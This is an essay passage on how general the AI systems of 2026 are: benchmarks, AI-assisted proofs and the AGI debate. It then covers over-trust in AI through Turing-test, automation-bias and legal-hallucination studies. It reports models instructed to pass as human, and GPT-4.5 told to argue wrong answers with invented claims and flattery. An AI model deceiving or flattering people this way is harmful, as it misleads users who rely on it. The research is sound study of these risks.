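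Pachocki also attributes most of OpenAI's sharp improvement in pretraining during 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to AI automation. But he thinks AI systems could conceivably produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as they have just done in mathematics.

Lloyd doubted that a computer would raise itself to superhuman ability without people, and none has yet done so, but his reasons no longer look good. Learning machines are already helping to improve their successors, even though they need far more examples than a teenager does. A shortage of raw processing power, which Lloyd thought was the easy part, may hold them back. In Greenblatt's model, a hundred times as much research labour with no extra computing would make progress only about thirteen times as fast, because the new researchers would spend much of their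 time waiting for a free machine to test their ideas.

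## How general the systems of 2026 are

An AI system that can do part of a researcher's job is far more general than Watson. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might one day look back on it as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". If they were right, "constrained" no longer describes the best AI that people can build.

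Neither man is a neutral judge. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. Huang had also announced AGI before (TechRadar, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’*). Brockman was less definite, and later left open whether the AGI era began with Astra, the model before it or the next one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

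The AGI Society, a research association, examined the evidence a week after the release. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. One of these is Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Astra's benchmark scores were uneven. It got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer. But it got only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which requires typing commands, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The tests differ in difficulty, so these percentages are only a rough measure of Astra's relative strengths.

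Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports Gary Marcus's complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten tasks, and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus thinks Astra can do one or two. But the ten include writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery, so nearly everyone would fail some of them too.

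### Games without instructions

OpenAI emphasised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, designed the games to test how well a system learns something new. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win, so memorised facts are little help. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

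The foundation first tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with that baseline, so a score of 60% does not mean it solved 60% of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main results for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, each with a different *harness*. A harness is the software around a model that determines what tools it can use and what it remembers between requests.

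In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why the harness matters so much. The company's models reason privately before each move. The foundation's standard harness discarded this reasoning after the move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's own software keeps the reasoning and summarises the record when it gets too long. These two changes raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

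Astra's scores show the same effect. In the standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only partly right. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help in July and scored 38.3%, although on a different set of games, so most of the improvement since then probably came from the model.

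The 99.9% figure is the better measure of what the whole system can do. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and the foundation didn't ask its human players to play without it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games. The foundation nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down. Astra could do this only partly, so some of its generality depends on a harness that provides the right kind of memory.

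Astra also learned quickly. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. Lloyd's complaint that machines learn slowly is still true of training, but a trained model can now learn some new things from less experience than a person needs.

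The foundation says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the games measure one part of intelligence, and that he was very confident Astra would fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

### Whether the scores are genuine

Landgrebe and Smith object more generally to evidence of this kind, arguing that high scores largely reflect developers' efforts to do well on particular tests and *contamination*, in which test questions or answers get into the training data. They cite researchers who hid some of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and found that commercial models could guess the missing words. A model probably couldn't do that unless the questions were in its training data.

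Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects, on which the best models scored about 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after examining 138 problems that a strong model often failed and finding serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. OpenAI also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

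Remembering a solution makes a model's score too high, but some of the faulty tests rejected working programs, which makes it too low. A newer version of the benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes code that was never public, and the leading models at first scored only about 23% on it. Landgrebe and Smith admit that its problems are also longer and harder, so contamination can't account for the whole difference.

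Selective reporting can raise scores without contamination. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the highest-scoring one. If ten versions are equally good and luck typically moves each version's rating up or down by 10 points, the highest-rated version will score about 15 points too high on average.

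Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines. The best score at its launch in January 2025 was about 8%, and Astra later scored 57.2% using tools. Models have certainly improved, but many of the questions had been public for more than a year and a half when Astra was tested, and nobody outside the companies can easily tell how much that raised its score. FrontierMath is better protected because most of its problems are private. The best score on its hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later.

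Landgrebe and Smith concede that a bad test doesn't show that the ability is missing. Their paper is dated 9 October 2026, and the best evidence against the charge of contamination came in the following two months.

### Proofs that nobody could copy

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function. For suitable numbers s, this is the sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

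Mathematicians extend the function to other values of s, including complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have a real part of ½.

The zeros matter because they control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives an example. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a formula due to Carl Friedrich Gauss estimates about 78,627. If the hypothesis is true, the error in an estimate of this kind for the primes up to x, once x is more than a few thousand, is always less than:

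√x × ln x / (8π)

For a million, that limit is about 550, and the actual error is 129. Without the hypothesis, mathematicians could guarantee only a much weaker limit for very large numbers.

In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a known result about how many of the zeros obey the rule, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035.

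Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge used a series of transformations instead, and that Claude determined how many the proof required. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he isn't yet an expert in parts of the argument.

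The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel checks the steps using basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Lean can't check whether the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis, so the checkers compared it with the standard version. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified both the statement and the proof within a day. Another team has since cut the proof to about 76,000 lines.

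On 2 December Anthropic released Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. When a globe turns, its axis stays in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space in which lengths and angles make sense, must similarly map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample.

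*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of this proof that passed three separate checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the proof is about Hilbert spaces. In the 1980s, mathematicians had already found counterexamples on Banach spaces, which are more general. Two papers from 2023 argued that none exist on Hilbert spaces, so a model that only repeated the recent literature would have given the wrong answer.

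Contamination can't explain results like these, because no solution existed that could have leaked into the training data. The models had certainly been trained on descriptions of earlier techniques, but all mathematicians learn from earlier work too. Researchers don't yet know how original the ideas are. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard says in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that it is too early to tell whether the Riemann proof builds new theory or mostly combines existing methods.

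The proofs are weaker evidence of generality, because abilities spread over several systems don't add up to one general system. The Riemann and invariant subspace results came from models that Anthropic had not released, and the AGI Society points out that OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids came from an internal model more capable than Astra. But a public model can do striking work too. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, with a formula short enough for a single social media post. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* notes that the two-dimensional case is still open.

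Mathematics also suits machines because failed attempts cost little. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

A proof checker can discard failed attempts at a proof, but nobody can repeat a court case or a surgical operation 500 times and keep the best result.

### The argument in *Nature*

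Some researchers had concluded long before Astra that general AI already existed. In February 2026 Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered their own question with a yes. Their case, published as a comment in *Nature*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do, across many subjects and with real competence in each.
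2. It doesn't have to be perfect, master every subject, work like a brain or surpass people. No individual person is perfect or masters every subject.
3. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines in the same way.
4. Language models already show more than people usually demand of each other.

Erika Johnson, who summarised the argument for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy. The next includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues thought models had reached the first two levels. The proofs of November and December suggest that models have now reached the third in mathematics.

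In *AI and the human mind*, a reply also published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison with people. He writes that nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, but engineers know that language models do it by statistically predicting the next piece of text. He argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to credit them with intelligence.

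But knowing that a model predicts text doesn't explain how it found a proof, just as knowing that neurons fire doesn't explain how Riemann thought of his hypothesis. Vannacci's standard is also too strict. He would accept general AI only if a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, people would fail the same test, though they would be no less intelligent.

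The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to the third premise. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he imagines an enormous look-up table that lists a good reply to every possible message. The table would converse perfectly, yet nobody would call it intelligent. How a system produces its answers is therefore evidence of whether it is intelligent, and it isn't prejudice to treat a computer differently from a person.

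Maudlin is right that behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence in his sense. But the table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^80 strings of twenty words, roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin knows this and replies that language models show how an unintelligent system can be much smaller, but that assumes the models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues dispute. Like Searle's argument, his objection has little bearing on general AI in the sense of ability.

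Two other replies on Daily Nous do concern ability. In one, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, then dismiss the demand for physical skills as bias in favour of people. Chen and colleagues mention Stephen Hawking, whose intelligence did not depend on being able to move. His example is a good reason to leave strength and dexterity out of the definition, but some manual tasks, such as finding out why an unfamiliar machine has broken down, also require a lot of thought.

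Will Conner suggests that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues reply that an oracle that spoke only when questioned could still be intelligent, but Conner finds this argument much too hasty. ARC-AGI-3 has since provided some evidence on this question, because Astra had to work out the goal of each game for itself, although it did not decide to play.

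### What is still missing

Demis Hassabis doesn't think that general AI has arrived, but in October 2026 he said it could be only two or three years away. The previous December he had said five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In April he had listed what was missing: models do not keep learning from experience, they lose track of information over long tasks, and they are inconsistent because they still make elementary mistakes in reasoning. That list predates Astra, and better memory software has since made models less likely to lose track of information.

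The lack of continual learning is harder to fix from outside the model. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games while playing them, but this didn't change its weights. Over a year in an office, a new employee learns which customers complain and which figures are unreliable. An AI system can save notes about such things, but it has to find the right note at the right time, and it doesn't improve with practice the way a person does.

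Inconsistency matters most in long jobs. If a job has twenty steps and a system gets each one right 98% of the time, the chance of getting through all of them without a mistake is:

0.98^20 ≈ 67%

The best models can now finish software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, partly because they notice and correct their own mistakes. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which suggests that it often fails at less impressive work.

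The pioneers of AGI research disagree about whether these gaps matter. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AI became general with the first large language models, which were not very good but could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach thinks that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel complains that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself and is merely faster, though a system that could do everything he can, only faster, could fairly be called general AI.

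### Where "constrained" still fits

"Constrained" no longer describes the breadth of the leading models well. They can attempt most cognitive tasks that people do at a desk, from translation to research mathematics, and can learn some unfamiliar ones within a session. They are still constrained in tasks that require a body or months of accumulated experience. The lack of accumulated experience is the more serious limit under the definition of general AI used here, which includes learning to do what people can learn.

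The same system can perform far above most people at one task and below a competent clerk at another. The word "constrained" fits the tasks it does unreliably, but it is a poor description of a system that can prove theorems.

Autonomy has also increased. Dennett wrote in 2019 that AI systems lacked goals, strategies and the capacity for self-criticism. When ARC Prize's testers let Astra write its own programs, it showed strategy and a practical kind of self-criticism by writing one program to solve a maze, another to model the patrols, and a third to check its predictions against what happened. The larger goals still come from people. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) observes that human researchers set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis, which had been his ambition since he was a student.

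Scores and proofs cannot show whether these systems have minds, for the same reason that good answers did not settle the question in Searle's room. The systems also have nothing to lose, which was Dennett's reason for denying that they could take responsibility. An error in the Riemann proof would have embarrassed Alpöge but not Claude. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof, under rules that its president says date from "a pre-AI era". The institute has not decided whether to pay Alpöge, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

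## Mistaking a constrained system for a strong one

Alpöge was there to answer for the Riemann proof, but Dennett feared that people would hand important decisions to AI systems and leave nobody accountable. He expected this to happen gradually. A system with a human-like manner encourages people to believe that it understands them, so they trust its advice and eventually let it make decisions that it cannot answer for.

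Over-attribution means crediting a system with more understanding, reliability or responsibility than it has. People can overestimate one of these without overestimating the others. A doctor may know that a diagnostic program understands nothing and still rely on it too much.

### ELIZA, Cog and the Turing test

Dennett's first example is ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for a keyword in what the user had typed, changed "my" to "your" and fitted the words into a ready-made sentence. A user who typed "I am unhappy about my job" might get the reply "How long have you been unhappy about your job?" If ELIZA found no keyword, it replied with a stock phrase such as "Please go on." The program contained no information about jobs or unhappiness. Yet Weizenbaum's secretary,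 who knew he had written it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Such reactions dismayed Weizenbaum, and Dennett thinks he was right to worry.

Dennett had seen people react to a robot in much the same way. In Brockman's transcript of the Brooklyn debate, he describes working with Rodney Brooks at MIT on Cog, a humanoid robot whose eyes followed people across the room. Dennett once took a teaching assistant to see it when its arm was clamped to a bench, apart from its body. She shook its hand and screamed, "It's alive!" The arm had elastic parts that made it move smoothly, which was enough to make it seem alive to her. Some MIT students were already meeting to discuss people's moral obligations to Cog, which Dennett says was nowhere near conscious.

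A scream is poor evidence of what somebody believes, but controlled evidence also suggests that manner matters. In the standard version of Alan Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026) analysed 1,023 such games in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, having first released the results in 2025. The players were 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. Each played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator held both conversations on a split screen for up to five minutes.

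Jones and Bergen gave some of the models only a short instruction to pass as human and background information such as recent news. They told others to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. If interrogators can't tell a machine from a person, they should pick the machine about half the time.

| System | Instructions | Interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
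| GPT-4.5 | Play the character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Play the character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Pass as human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Pass as human | 36% |
| ELIZA | Its 1960s rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Pass as human | 21% |

The two GPT-4.5 rows are the best evidence for Dennett's complaint about "Disneyfication", his term for adding charming human touches to a machine. The model had the same abilities in both rows, and changing its manner doubled its success. Interrogators also paid far more attention to manner than to ability, making small talk in 61% of games and testing knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. People who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots did no better than anyone else.

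Longer conversations didn't help interrogators much. When Jones and Bergen repeated the test with fifteen-minute games, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) also reports a pass in a smaller Finnish-language test with 36 participants.

These interrogators mistook a machine for a person, but Weizenbaum's secretary made a different mistake. She confided in ELIZA even though she knew it was a program. The Turing test measures only the first mistake. To find out whether people trust a system too much, researchers have to make it give them bad advice and see who takes it.

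### Experiments with bad advice

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems *automation bias*. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in conversations. In the first experiment, 123 students answered thirty questions about subjects such as physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of them with "an advisor", which was GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

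For the first four discussions, the advisor was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. The students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, the advisor always argued against the student's answer to a question the student had felt unsure about. Of the students whose advisor had always been right, 95% switched answers, compared with 80% of those whose advisor had been right half the time and 61% of those whose advisor had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

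The figure of 95% looks alarming, but those students were behaving sensibly. A simple way to estimate how likely an advisor is to be right next time, after it has been right s times out of n, is Laplace's rule of succession:

chance of being right = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

After four right answers out of four, the estimate is 5/6, or 83%. A student who is unsure of a question should then follow the advisor every time, even though it will sometimes be wrong. After four wrong answers out of four, the estimate is 1/6, or 17%, and the student should do the opposite of its advice. The 61% who followed it anyway are much clearer evidence of excessive trust.

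Other experiments in the series tested what happens when nobody tells people the right answers. With feedback, participants adopted the answers of helpful models 67% of the time and those of unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which Jones and colleagues do not count as a real difference. So people could adjust their trust only if somebody told them when the model was wrong. Users of real chatbots seldom get such feedback, because they mostly ask about things they don't know.

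The series also gives some support to Dennett's view that manner matters. A conversation with the model persuaded people substantially more often than a line that only stated the answer, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. But conversations also contain arguments, so manner may not account for all of the difference.

Medical studies suggest that people will follow a system even when it has no human-like manner. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Beside each picture was a suggested grade for how suspicious it looked, supposedly from a new AI product. The product had no name, face or personality, and the radiologists did not chat with it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and twelve of the other forty were wrong. The most experienced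 radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

Doctors trained in AI also make such mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a twenty-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss in those cases was probably about 28 points.

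That trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of right advice rather than the harm of wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises another study, of 223 healthcare professionals, that also measured accuracy without advice. Wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline.

How often people give in to an AI system varies a great deal. In 560 assessments of tissue samples, pathology experts crossed a diagnostic threshold to agree with an AI system 67 times, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake, while 38, about 7% of all assessments, replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. That percentage would be higher if it counted only the assessments in which the system was wrong, so it isn't directly comparable with the radiologists' figures. Time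 pressure did not make the experts give in more often, but it did make their errors larger.

People also follow bad advice because checking it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

One successful countermeasure was to warn doctors about the particular case. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors consulted ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other companies' models. Their scores were 7.6 points higher than the other half's. The benefit may be smaller in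 practice because the researchers had planted the errors. When ChatGPT makes an error on its own, the other models may make the same one, and the light would then be green.

### Invented cases in court

Court decisions record many cases in which lawyers didn't check what a language model wrote. A language model writes text that is likely to come next, so it can produce a citation with two parties, a court and a year for a case that doesn't exist. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, lists court decisions about such inventions. He had identified 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026). He doesn't try to count every fake citation, and he can't count the ones that judges missed.

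Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025. It also reports an analysis of 3,609 individual errors. In 53%, the cited case did not exist, in 26% the filing misrepresented a real case, and in 20% it attributed invented words to a judge. People without a lawyer were responsible for 60% of the American cases.

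The problem may have peaked. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the worldwide number of cases fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Better models and more careful lawyers could explain the fall, but so could judges who no longer bother to write about the problem. Nobody knows how many filings use AI without mishap, so the database can't show how risky it is to use a chatbot for legal research.

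Professionals still make this mistake, even when a lot of money is at stake. Journalists found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a senior judge's ruling that an AI system had made up. In another case, the problem was the user's request rather than misplaced trust in AI. A police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot for a "tear-jerking" victim statement that would secure the highest sentence.

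Invented citations fit Dennett's account only partly. The barrister probably didn't think that the system had a mind. Computers usually retrieve records exactly, so a lawyer who sees a case name with a date may assume that the program looked it up. That lawyer overestimates the chatbot's reliability by mistaking it for a database rather than a person. Responsibility didn't pass to the machine either, because the courts blamed whoever had filed the document. Recorded fines in the United States exceed $1.15 million.

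### Dennett's remedies

Dennett's 2019 essay proposes that societies use law to defend the difference between tools and colleagues. He wants people to condemn humanoid embellishments as false advertising, and he would hold anyone who encourages too much trust in a system morally and legally accountable. Operators of powerful systems would need a licence, as pharmacists and crane operators do, and a bond, meaning money or insurance to cover the damage if they fail. He expects insurers would then press manufacturers to search for weaknesses in their products and publish lists of them even longer than the lists of side effects in drug advertisements.

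To get the licence, an operator would have to pass an inverted Turing test. In Turing's version a machine tries to fool a judge, but in Dennett's "the judge is on trial". Candidates would question a system to find its gaps and the points where it oversteps its competence, and those who failed could not operate it.

The Turing-test results support the ban on embellishments, since playing a character made GPT-4.5 twice as convincing. But the radiologists followed suggestions that had no embellishments, so a ban would leave much of the problem unsolved. It would also be unpopular, since Dennett himself predicted that care of the elderly would become the main market for AI and that lonely customers would want a companion.

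The evidence on training is mixed. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, to identify targets and then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to over-trust than 702 members of the public who had done the same task. This doesn't prove that training was the reason, because people who choose a military academy may differ from the public in other ways. Twenty hours of lessons did not protect the doctors in Pakistan. Some licensed lawyers have also filed invented cases in court, although a law licence does not test knowledge of chatbots.

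The inverted Turing test is the most promising of Dennett's ideas because candidates would see a system fail and learn where it fails, an opportunity the students in the no-feedback experiments lacked. However, the licence would be hard to keep up to date. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by the time Jones and Bergen repeated their Turing test, and a judge who had learned that model's weaknesses would have had to start again with GPT-5.

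### Counterfeit people

By 2023 Dennett was more worried about deception. In an *Atlantic* essay quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he argued that AI now let anyone create "counterfeit people" who can pass for real online. He called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted governments to outlaw making them and passing them on, as they do with counterfeit money.

Money is useful only while people can assume that most of it is genuine. Dennett thinks conversation depends on a similar assumption, so counterfeit people would do enormous damage to trust even if people learned reliable ways to expose them. He also argues that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. Whoever controls counterfeit people could exploit voters' fears to talk them into policies that leave them open to further manipulation, or could exhaust them until they stop paying attention.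 He adds that counterfeit people, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce.

Some readers of Daily Nous thought this contradicted Dennett's own philosophy. He had argued for decades that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer helps predict its behavior, an approach he called the *intentional stance*. They asked why a chatbot would be counterfeit if treating it as a believer is useful. Another reader gave a good answer. Dennett never held that everything with beliefs is a person, so a chatbot could have beliefs of a sort and still be a fake person.

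Jones and Bergen's results confirm that a cheap program can pass for a person in a short chat. They don't show that counterfeit people can subvert a democracy, and Dennett's essay supports that claim only with the reasoning above. But his proposals are worthwhile even if the danger is much smaller than he thought, because honest businesses lose little by admitting that a chatbot is a chatbot.

The main technical proposal is a watermark. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings, the EURion constellation, that stops photocopiers from copying them. Dennett wanted AI companies to put a similar hidden pattern in their systems' output, and phone and computer manufacturers to install software that displays a warning when it finds one. He proposed "horrific penalties" for removing the pattern and wanted companies held liable for any misuse of their products. Watermarks work better in pictures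 and audio than in text, because a short message has little room for a hidden pattern and a user can easily reword it.

Several laws now require disclosures of the kind Dennett wanted. Since July 2019 California has banned using a bot to sell something or influence a vote while hiding that it is a bot. Since January 2026 the state has also required companies that offer companion chatbots to say clearly that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable user might think otherwise. The European Union's AI Act has had a broader rule in effect since August 2026, which requires companies to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The Act also requires developers to mark AI-generated pictures, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect.

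These laws don't prohibit a charming voice or a human name, or require users to have a licence. They deal with deception much better than with over-attribution. Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was talking to a program, and the doctors in both trials knew they were consulting ChatGPT.

### Whether better systems reduce the danger

A system that makes fewer mistakes gives people fewer chances to trust it wrongly, but it may also make them less watchful. The two effects combine like this:

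uncaught errors = decisions × error rate × share of errors that people miss

Suppose a hospital uses a program for 1,000 decisions. The program gets 10% of them wrong and the staff miss 30% of its errors, so 30 errors get through. If a better program gets only 1% wrong, but the staff become so trusting that they miss 90% of its errors, 9 get through. Even if the staff stopped checking altogether, only 10 would get through. For a given set of decisions, a large improvement in accuracy will usually outweigh the loss of vigilance.

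Reliable systems do make people less vigilant, though. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In the students' experiment, an advisor with a perfect record persuaded participants of a false answer 96% of the time, while one that had been right half the time did so 71% of the time. A reliable system's remaining errors may also be harder to spot, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. Staff who rarely find a mistake may also lose the skill of finding one.

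The total number of uncaught errors can still grow, because people use better systems more. If the hospital relied on the improved program for 5,000 decisions instead of 1,000, 45 errors would get through, which is more than before. The hospital might also start using the program for more serious decisions. Whether it would be worse off overall depends on how many mistakes the doctors would have made without the program.

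Uneven ability is a harder problem. It is safe to assume that a person who can do research mathematics can also fill in a form. The same assumption fails for GPT-6 Astra, which can do research-level mathematics but often fails at more ordinary work. As systems get better at difficult tasks, people may trust them more with easy ones without good reason.

Progress also affects the three kinds of over-attribution differently. As systems become more reliable, it becomes less of a mistake to consider them reliable. Dennett accepted that a tool could become so powerful that experts would be right to prefer its verdict to their own. But a more accurate system has no more to lose than its predecessor, so it is no better able to take responsibility. More capable systems also make better counterfeits, so progress increases the danger Dennett described in 2023, even as it reduces much of the danger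 he described in 2019.

### Treating a capable agent as a mere tool

People can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a system. One form is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

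Another mistake is to treat an agent as only a tool. In Brooklyn, Brockman read out a question from Stuart Russell, who asked whether Dennett had left out the middle ground between conscious beings and tools. Russell suggested that a program could have explicit goals in the real world and be extremely good at achieving them without being conscious. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems need not be conscious "in any interesting way". Chalmers thought that goals and the power to achieve them would be "enough to get the party going".

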